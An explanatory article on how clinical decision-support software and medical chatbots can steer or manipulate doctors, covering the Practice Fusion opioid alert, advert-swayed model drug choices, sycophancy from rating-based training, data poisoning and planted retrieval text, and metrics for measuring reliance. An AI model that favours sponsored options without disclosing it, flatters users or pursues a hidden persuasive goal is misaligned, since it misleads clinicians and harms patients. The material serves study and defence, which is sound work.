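# How software advice can manipulate doctors' decisions, and how that influence is measured

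## What does it mean to manipulate a doctor's reliance on software advice?

Advice software is any program that gives a clinician a recommendation, warning, ranking or explanation about a patient. Hospitals and vendors usually call it clinical decision support, and it ranges from a pop-up about a drug allergy to a chatbot that answers questions. The doctor still makes the decision and signs the order. Reliance is how far that decision depends on the software's advice. It shows in behaviour rather than stated trust, so a doctor who says in a survey that she distrusts the software but orders whatever it recommends relies on it heavily.

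A blood analyser or heart monitor gives a reading that the doctor must interpret, whereas advice software supplies the interpretation. Sánchez (2026) makes this contrast in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, and adds that such interpretations enter the doctor's deliberation directly. This makes the software useful, but it also lets anyone who shapes its output influence the doctor's decision.

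### Five kinds of advice and one patient

Most advice software falls into five kinds. An alert is a message that appears when a patient's record matches a rule. A risk score condenses the record into a number, such as the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader marks suspicious areas on a scan or in live video. A treatment recommender ranks or preselects drugs, doses and tests. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, using a large language model, which is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it.

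Suppose a man of 71 arrives at an emergency department with fever, cough and confusion. He takes the blood thinner warfarin for an irregular heartbeat, and his kidneys work poorly. A nurse enters his pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and a high sepsis score appears beside his name before the doctor has met him. The score affects whom the doctor sees first and what she suspects. On his chest X-ray, image-reading software outlines a patch in the right lung. The doctor settles on pneumonia and asks a chatbot which antibiotic suits a patient with weak kidneys. It names levofloxacin and gives references. She opens the order screen, where a treatment recommender lists the options for pneumonia with the first box already ticked. When she selects levofloxacin, an alert interrupts her to warn that the drug can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding. She can go back, plan extra blood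 tests or override the alert before she signs the order.

The doctor could see all five pieces of advice before she placed the order, but she could not see any drug that someone had left off the list or any alert that nobody had written.

The evidence that such tools help is uneven, and Sánchez finds it strongest for reading images. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 participants, radiologists working with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. A sepsis score already used in hospitals did much worse when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a randomised trial of written cases, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference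 that could easily be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%. An accurate tool therefore does not guarantee that doctors will make accurate decisions, and the harm from a bad tool depends on how often doctors follow it as well as on its error rate.

### How widely doctors use it

The largest count of use so far is for OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians ask an AI system medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a news report of October 2026, describes a *JAMA* study of about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the clinicians in the study sent about 270 million questions. Of these, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, especially treatment and management. Diagnosis accounted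 for 13.9%.

Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, notes that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam-style questions. Doctors mostly ask about other things, and the reliability of those answers remains largely unknown. Many also ask about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that such questions made up 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share and 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce. A doctor working outside her field, or early in her career, is presumably less likely to notice that an answer is wrong or lopsided.

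These figures measure exposure, not reliance. The researchers counted and classified questions but did not check the answers or whether anyone acted on them. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the platform. These ties are a reason to treat the framing with some care, but hardly a reason to doubt that use is enormous.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Much of that use is for paperwork. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, which is closer to advice, up 26 percentage points from 2024. 88% of the physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

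### Error, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose levofloxacin was the wrong choice for the man with pneumonia. The simplest explanation is that the chatbot made an accidental mistake from which nobody stood to gain. If the doctor followed its advice even though her own judgement or the chart would have led her to a different choice, she showed automation bias. The term describes her response, and it applies whether the bad advice was accidental or planted.

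Software advice steers doctors when it pushes their decisions in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Errors in the advice have this effect when they tend to favour one option, but not when they vary in all directions. The target option is the diagnosis, drug or test that the advice pushes towards. Steering is often welcome. The warfarin alert, for example, steers the doctor away from a bleeding risk, openly and for a reason she can check.

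Philosophers usually call that last feature persuasion, or more exactly rational persuasion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as offering someone reasons that they can think about and evaluate. Coercion closes off options until only one is reasonable. The target of persuasion or coercion usually knows what is going on. Manipulation, on this account, means intentionally influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A manipulator can do this through deception, but also with a default setting or a first number chosen to sway the person's own estimate.

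According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of those ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and attention should go to what is relevant. Noggle's 2025 version treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Whether the influence is hidden becomes secondary, which is an advantage because most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are visible. A similar case in medicine would be an alert that reappears until a tired doctor gives in.

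On either account, a manipulator need not state anything false. In an invented example, the man recovers, and the doctor asks a chatbot whether to move him from warfarin to a newer blood thinner. The reply says that the newer drug cut strokes by a third in a large trial, needs no regular blood tests, and was preferred by most patients. All of this is true, but the reply omits that strokes fell from 3 to 2 in every 100 patients a year, while serious bleeding among patients with weak kidneys rose from 2 to 5. A doctor who checks every sentence against its reference will find no error but will still be wrong about what is best for this patient. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example, in which someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane mentions real recent crashes. Wording can also influence a choice when nothing is omitted.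 Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of 90% survival than of 10% mortality.

### Four marks, and the quarrel over intent

Carroll and colleagues wanted to characterise manipulation in a way that fits AI systems, which often do things their designers neither planned nor foresaw. They identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not claim that manipulation requires all four, and they find problems with each.

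A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings has an incentive to sound certain if users rate certainty highly. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why language models so often sound authoritative when wrong. But a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and it could in principle behave manipulatively by chance, without one.

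Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, but they ask what the person must be unaware of. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may know that a program ranks the drugs on her screen but not that a sponsor paid for the ranking.

Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and choosing that baseline involves a value judgement. The choice is easier in medicine than in politics because guidelines often supply a baseline, though they help less when two drugs work equally well and one costs ten times as much. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason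 for themselves, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off. For example, if a chatbot tricks a doctor into prescribing the right drug, the doctor suffers process harm but not outcome harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional. Susser and colleagues define it that way, and so does Noggle, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. If they are right, a chatbot that became overconfident through training has not manipulated anyone, unless one can ascribe intentions to the chatbot or find them in the company. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about the means, and she thinks they can be unaware of that aim. Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation can be unintentional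 because it is a kind of negligence, in which manipulators do not care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies this view to design, where a web page can serve a manipulative function even if no person or group intended the outcome.

The hard case is a program that tries out many screen layouts and keeps whichever sells most. It may well end up with a layout that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with dropping it. If manipulation requires intent, then intent has to be measured, and there is no agreement on how to do that. They speak of intent when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which is hard to establish from outside. One promising sign would be that the system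 changes its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. A definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system produced once while exploring at random.

Manipulation, as defined here, is steering that serves an aim the clinician does not know about and that works by bypassing her reasoning instead of informing it. The aim may be a company's sales, as when an opioid maker paid for alerts in US health-record software, or a hospital's savings, or merely a score that the software was trained to increase. A court may need to decide what the company intended, but the doctor and the patient are in the same position either way, so for studying medical decisions it seems better to ask what aim the advice serves. The definition excludes nagging alerts whose purpose everybody knows, which count only as steering, and errors that serve no aim, however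 many patients they hurt.

### What the advice changes

Software advice can change what a doctor orders without changing what she believes. It can also change her beliefs about the patient, a treatment or the software itself. She may come to believe that this patient has pneumonia and not heart failure, that the newer blood thinner is the better drug for people with weak kidneys, or that the chatbot is dependable on doses. The belief about the patient matters mainly while she is treating him. The belief about the drug affects how she treats every similar patient. The belief about the chatbot affects how much weight she gives its next answer on any subject, so a run of good advice could make a later piece of bad advice more dangerous.

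The direct effect of advice is the difference between what a doctor orders after seeing it and what she would have ordered for the same patient without it. Belief change is a change in what she thinks about the patient, the medicine or the tool, and it can affect later cases in which she sees no advice. The two may be hard to tell apart within one case, because advice often changes the order by changing her mind about the patient. But each can also occur without the other. A doctor in a hurry who leaves a pre-ticked box unchanged has followed the advice and may believe nothing new. Another doctor reads the reply about the blood thinner and keeps her current patient on warfarin because he is doing well, but switches her next three patients off it.

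Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour separately in experiments on health, finance and public policy. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms and asked them to rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a language model that had a hidden goal, while others read static cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave a final view and received two requests to act on it, one for a commitment in principle and one for money. The model could shift both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The participants were members of the public, not doctors, so we can infer little about a clinic from the size of the shifts. Still, the inconsistent link between tactics and success is a reason not to judge advice software by its text alone.

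## Who gains from steering doctors, and has it been done?

When doctors write a prescription, they decide which company gets paid, but they don't pay the bill. Drug companies have long tried to influence prescriptions, mainly by sending sales representatives to doctors' offices. Advice software lets them reach doctors much closer to the moment of decision, and at least one opioid maker has paid for that access.

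The seller was Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free electronic health-record software. Part of its income came from drug companies that paid for alerts. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020). It also accepted as true the department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), a detailed account that draws heavily on company emails.

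The buyer appears in the court papers only as "Pharma Co. X". The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, based on a Reuters report with unnamed sources. Purdue would not confirm this to Mann (2020), an NPR reporter, but said it was cooperating with investigators.

### From screening tool to sales tool

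The two companies began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered helping doctors judge whether a patient was suited to long-term opioid treatment, partly by checking for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped the idea. By 2015 doctors had grown warier of opioids, and the average dose of the drugmaker's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion presented its software as a way to counteract the decline.

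The product was an extended-release opioid, a pill that releases its drug slowly. Such pills are highly addictive, and the US label reserved this one for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control. Practice Fusion's sales staff proposed to target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the drugmaker. One employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. He told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

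The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. An internal email after a September 2015 meeting with the drugmaker's marketing staff noted how little they cared about the study: "For them, this was all about marketing." The drugmaker paid about $960,000, mostly for the alert, with the cost split equally among three opioid brands. In the contract, both companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of the drugmaker's products.

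### What the doctor saw

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three steps. First, it encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second message suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third message asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

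The alert steered doctors by repeatedly drawing their attention to pain and then presenting opioids as one ordinary option among several. The menu contained nothing false, and no message told the doctor to prescribe an opioid. Marketing staff helped design the alert. One of them, who was not a physician, suggested a box for recording that the doctor had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to make the doctor reconsider the current treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience in treating pain, approved adding extended-release opioids to the options.

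In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read it and left its recommendations out of the alert.

| Federal guideline, March 2016 | The pain alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Opioids stood on an equal footing with other treatments |
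| Start with immediate-release opioids | Immediate-release and extended-release opioids shared one line of the menu |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | The menu offered them for less than severe pain, and to patients who had never taken an opioid |

The companies took much of the menu from a medical journal article about opioid abuse. They added opioids to the article's list of treatments but left out its risk factors for overdose and its tools for spotting patients likely to become addicted. Mann reported that Christina Nolan, the federal prosecutor in Vermont, said the drugmaker had also rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the pop-ups.

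In criminal charges that include more than the company admitted, the Department of Justice (2020) quoted a list of concerns from one of the drugmaker's physicians, including that the companies "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". This comes very close to describing manipulation, because the alert worked only as long as doctors took it for neutral medical guidance.

By the end of November 2016 the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 clinicians. Practice Fusion told the drugmaker that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release opioids. A lawyer for the drugmaker had doubts and considered pausing the programme, but it continued until the spring of 2019. By then the alert had fired about 230 million times.

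### What the law punished

The US Anti-Kickback Statute forbids knowingly and wilfully asking for or accepting payment in return for recommending or arranging an order that a federal health programme may pay for. Practice Fusion admitted doing this and conspiring with the drugmaker to do it. Because the offence lies in the payment, prosecutors did not have to prove that the alert had harmed a patient or even changed a prescription. A pain specialist who wrote the same menu without payment would not have broken this law, although the menu would have steered doctors just as much.

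Of the $145 million, a little over $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims. The civil settlement covered the opioid alert, 13 other alerts that drug companies had sponsored, and claims that Practice Fusion had misled the body that certified its software. The company has not admitted the allegations about the 13 other alerts, but they suggest that the opioid deal was part of a regular business of selling alerts.

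The prosecutors agreed to hold back the criminal case as long as Practice Fusion published documents about its conduct and let an independent body approve any sponsored alert before use. According to Mann, none of its executives faced prosecution, and the company said it had deleted the sponsored alerts in 2019. Prosecutors later accused it of breaking the agreement. EHRIntelligence reported that the company settled the dispute with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

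The case came to light through legal compulsion. The Department of Justice noted in the agreement that Practice Fusion did not volunteer what had happened, even after prosecutors had formally demanded documents about the drugmaker. A doctor looking at the menu could hardly have discovered the facts.

### Did the alert change prescribing?

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The Department of Justice used that comparison to estimate that the alert led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, a figure that appears in the charges but not in the admitted facts. The comparison is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference, because the alert fired for patients in pain, and doctors who received it probably treated more of those patients to begin with.

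The two companies also presented contrary results at a public symposium, reporting that the share of treatment plans that mentioned opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But they counted mentions in the plans rather than prescriptions, and they did not look at extended-release opioids separately.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a much better comparison. They used federal records to find 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed, and compared them with physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other vendors' software. Almost nobody switched vendors, and nobody outside the deal could have known in 2011 that an opioid alert would arrive in 2016. This largely rules out the possibility that doctors chose the software because they liked opioids. Before the alert, the Practice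 Fusion users had prescribed slightly fewer long-acting opioids than the others.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Long-acting opioid claims under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, fell in both groups, but they fell less among doctors with the alert. The average Practice Fusion user went from 16.2 claims a year in 2013 to 2015, before the alert, to 13.7 in 2016 to 2018, a fall of 2.5. The average for the other physicians fell by 3.6, from 17.5 to 13.9. After adjusting for differences between patients, physicians and areas, Li and Zhou estimated that the alert raised long-acting opioid claims by 5.9%, or about 0.8 claims per physician per year.

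Prescribing of short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to promote, did not change significantly, and neither did prescribing of antibiotics or antipsychotics. This makes it less likely that Practice Fusion users were prescribing more freely in general. The effect was largest, at about 18%, among physicians with no long-acting opioid claims in 2015, and it disappeared among those with around three. Experience with these drugs seems to have made doctors less susceptible to the alert.

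The study has only three years of data from before the alert, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The result remains statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the groups later drifted apart by up to three quarters of the largest year-to-year drift seen before the alert, but not if they drifted by the full amount. The size of some effects also depends on the statistical method. Li and Zhou first report an 11.4% rise in days of supply, but a method better suited to counts gives 5.2%, and they warn against reading the larger figure as a percentage. The two methods give fairly similar results for claims, so the estimated 5 to 6% increase in claims is more reliable.

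That effect is an average over everyone who had the software. Li and Zhou could not see which physicians read the alert or what they did for a particular patient, so they could not measure how often doctors who saw the menu followed it. They also found that the gap remained after the alert was gone, which raises the question of whether the alert's influence carried over. Even so, this is rare evidence from ordinary practice that paid steering changed what doctors prescribed. The average effect was modest, but it mattered because the software reached so many patients.

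### Chatbots that live on advertising

Like Practice Fusion, the question-answering platform OpenEvidence is free for doctors and charges drug companies to reach them. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) put its annualized revenue at more than $100 million, helped by targeted pharmaceutical advertising. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, reported that its valuation had reached $15 billion by October.

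The resemblance does not show that anyone has bought an answer. OpenEvidence's advertising policy (2024) states that advertisers cannot influence its answers and never will. The company describes its answer and advertising systems as "fully unconnected" and says it marks adverts clearly. It also argues that advertising keeps the service free for small practices as well as rich hospitals, which is a real benefit. However, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Protecting the Integrity of EHR Clinical Decision Support Tools* summarises a 2020 commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that cited the Practice Fusion case as a reason to keep decision support entirely free of commercial influence.

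Practice Fusion let a paying sponsor shape the advice itself. OpenEvidence will not do this if it keeps to its policy, but an advert beside an unbiased answer may still influence the doctor, and it can appear just as she is choosing a drug. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee drew a similar distinction in an email, warning a colleague that sponsored clinical advice had "legal implications", unlike a marketing programme in which a banner could "influence prescribing behavior". A doctor can recognise a banner as an advert and discount it, but she cannot check from her screen whether the systems for adverts and answers are really separate. OpenEvidence also reserves the right to change its policy at any time.

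General chatbots are moving in the same direction. OpenAI now accepts some health adverts in ChatGPT, under rules it changed four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WebMD Ignite began offering ChatGPT advertising to US hospital groups in November.

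Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested whether showing a model an advert changes which drug it picks, in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 vignettes, or written patient cases, each with four drugs to choose from. Physicians wrote the cases, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). In some runs, a clearly labelled advert for one of the drugs came just before the case. It described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. The models picked the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advert and 35% without it.

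Iamedicale's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) gives a fuller account in French. The three Gemini models shifted towards the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while Anthropic's three most advanced models showed no net effect. In four combinations of model and drug, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. The adverts changed which acceptable drug the models chose but did not lead them to recommend useless supplements or unsuitable treatments, so a reviewer who checked each answer against guidelines would have found nothing wrong. When the models explained their choice freely, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. Only about 30% of the answers mentioned the advert.

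No doctors took part, and the researchers put the advert directly into the question, which OpenEvidence says it does not do. The models were also the versions available in February 2026. The experiment does not show that any chatbot on sale gives sponsored answers or that doctors would follow them. It does show that adverts and answers have to be separated technically, because a label reading "advert" was not enough for most of these models.

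### Poisoned data and planted text

The influences described so far require a deal with the software company, or at least its permission. An outsider or a disloyal employee could try to slant the advice without either. A model learns from examples, so planting false ones in its training data can teach it a false association. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital network whose image-reading software begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because about 250 of its million training images were corrupted. Doctors already miss disease more often in some groups than in others, so the errors look like a familiar problem and nobody suspects an attack. The software has only learned to make one kind of mistake,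 so it contains no sponsored message for an investigator to find.

The hospital is invented, but the small number of poisoned examples comes from laboratory work. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough, with success rates typically of 60% or more. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the total, so adding more good data does not solve the problem. Applying this to hospitals takes more guesswork. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attacks on medical AI, state that these are "not documented incidents", and rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. They also estimate that detection might take 6 to 12 months or longer. Deliberate poisoning of a medical system for profit is therefore conjecture, though experiments support its main step.

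Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so someone who can alter or add to those documents can also influence the answer without changing the model's training. The planted text might be a slanted summary of the evidence or an instruction addressed to the model. Models receive documents and instructions as one stream of text and do not always distinguish between them. The advertising experiment suggests that an explicit instruction may not be necessary, since a plain product description shifted the choice of drug.

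A company could also influence the sources by legitimate means. OpenEvidence draws on leading journals and guidelines, and drug companies fund many of the trials that such journals publish. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes a 2026 keynote on how information reaches the point of care, which an adviser to OpenEvidence's chief executive gave to a society of medical publication professionals. Many people in that profession help drug companies publish their research. The talk was not improper, and it is not evidence of slanted answers. But people who plan publications now have a reason to consider how a chatbot will use them, and a one-sided literature would produce one-sided advice even from a chatbot that summarised it accurately.

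### Training that rewards approval

Advice can also become slanted without a sponsor or an attacker. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This works well when raters can recognise a good answer, but otherwise they may reward agreement and certainty, training the model to please people. Researchers call this sycophancy.

Suppose the doctor treating the man with pneumonia asks, "Levofloxacin would be fine here, wouldn't it?" An accurate reply would warn that taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. A busy doctor may give a better rating to a reply that agrees and adds a reference, and may never learn that the patient bled a week later. The software company gains a returning user, although nobody there decided to promote levofloxacin.

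Such advice pushes each doctor towards whatever she already favoured, not towards one fixed option, so an auditor who counted recommendations for each drug might find no slant. He would have to ask about the same patient several times, changing the doctor's stated opinion each time, and check whether the answer changed to match it. Companies can have other motives that slant advice without any sponsor. Fear of lawsuits, for example, may make a chatbot for patients overcautious.

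In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update was to a general chatbot rather than a clinical product, and its effect on doctors' decisions is unknown.

Attackers can also target user ratings. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an insider corrupts the feedback used to train a clinical chatbot until it favours certain medicines. They expect this to be very hard to detect, because the biased recommendations would look like ordinary differences in clinical practice.

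## How is reliance on advice scored in a single decision?

Slanted advice harms patients only if it changes what doctors decide, so detecting the harm requires measuring that change. Researchers have several ways to do this for a single decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little consensus about which measures to use. The choice matters because the same decisions can make doctors look dependent on the software by one measure and stubborn by another.

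*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides data for most of the measures. In it, 223 dermatologists each viewed 24 sets of pictures of skin lesions. For each set, they placed a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's estimate, and could then move the slider again. The researchers made the AI wrong in 5 of the 24 cases. An answer counted as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so an undecided answer in the middle always counted as wrong.

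| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

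Agreement rate = decisions that match the advice / all decisions

If two wrong answers count as a match, the dermatologists' final answers matched the advice in 3,611 of 5,352 decisions (67%). Their first answers, given before they saw any advice, already matched it in 3,399 (64%). Most of the agreement arose because the dermatologists and the software had looked at the same lesion and independently reached the same conclusion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI convinced someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Hospitals can often calculate only the agreement rate, because their records may show what the software recommended and what the doctor ordered, but not what the doctor would have ordered without the software.

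Experimenters get round this by asking people to decide, see the advice and decide again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. It allows a second measure:

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions where the first answer differed from it

The dermatologists initially disagreed with the AI in 1,953 decisions and switched to its answer in 221 of them, or 11%. Raees and Papangelis define the switch fraction as a share of all decisions, which gives about 4% here. A reported switch fraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

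A doctor may also change her answer for reasons other than the advice, perhaps just because she took a second look. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), a study of radiographers reading X-rays, defines decision switching to include changes that come from looking at the same information from a different perspective. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain and could revise their answers after receiving advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Gains this large probably came mostly from the advice, but every physician received it, so the study had no comparison group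 that answered twice without it.

Counting switches also misses advice that stops a doctor from changing her mind. In 543 decisions, a dermatologist gave a wrong first answer, received wrong advice, and was still wrong at the end. Some of these dermatologists might have reconsidered if the software had not agreed with them.

Having to write down a first answer may change how people use the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants came closer to the ideal level of reliance when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Results from studies that require a first answer may therefore not apply to a sepsis score that a doctor sees before meeting the patient.

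### How far an estimate moves

Doctors often think in probabilities, and advice may move a probability without changing a yes-or-no answer. Weight of advice measures this movement:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia, sees the software's estimate of 70%, and revises hers to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the software's estimate. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means she adopted it completely.

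The formula gives no score when the first estimate equals the advice, and it exaggerates small movements when the two are close. A doctor who goes from 68% to 74% after advice of 70% scores 3. Küper and colleagues limited such extreme scores by capping them at −1 and 1. An average can also mislead, because 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the doctors adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. The score also doesn't show whether the patient's treatment changed. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 40%. Moving from 30% to 50% after advice of 70% scores 0.5 and leads to a prescription. Moving from 50% to 70% after advice of 90% also scores 0.5, but the doctor would have prescribed antibiotics anyway.

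### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

A doctor should follow good advice and reject bad advice, but a switch fraction or a weight of advice combines the two. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculate two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / decisions where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

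Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / decisions where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

For the dermatologists, the first rate is 139 / 1,384, or 10%, and the second is 487 / 569, or 86%. The rates have to be read together, because a doctor who never changes her mind scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. These rates suggest that the highlighting mainly helped people accept correct advice. A plain switch fraction would have shown only that they followed the software more often.

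The choice of scoring rule can change the conclusion, as it does for the dermatologists. They gave in to wrong advice 14% of the time and accepted right advice 10% of the time, which suggests that they were worse than chance at telling the two apart. Yet by weight of advice, they relied slightly more on right advice. The cut-offs probably explain part of the difference. For a malignant lesion, a right answer of 65 becomes wrong if it falls to 58, even though the dermatologist has not accepted that the lesion is benign. A wrong answer of 35 has to rise to 61 before it counts as right. The two rates also come from different decisions, and lesions that a dermatologist misjudged at first were probably harder.

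Both rates exclude decisions in which the doctor's first answer already matched the advice, which make up 64% of the data here. That leaves fewer than three decisions per dermatologist for calculating relative self-reliance, far too few to judge an individual doctor.

### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a doctor starts diagnosing pneumonia in too many healthy patients after her hospital installs new software. She may have become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, or she may be just as good at it but need less evidence before she says "pneumonia". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of sick patients whom she calls sick, and the false alarm rate F, the share of healthy patients whom she calls sick:

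d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value d′ measures discrimination, and higher is better. The threshold, c, is negative when the doctor says "sick" on relatively little evidence.

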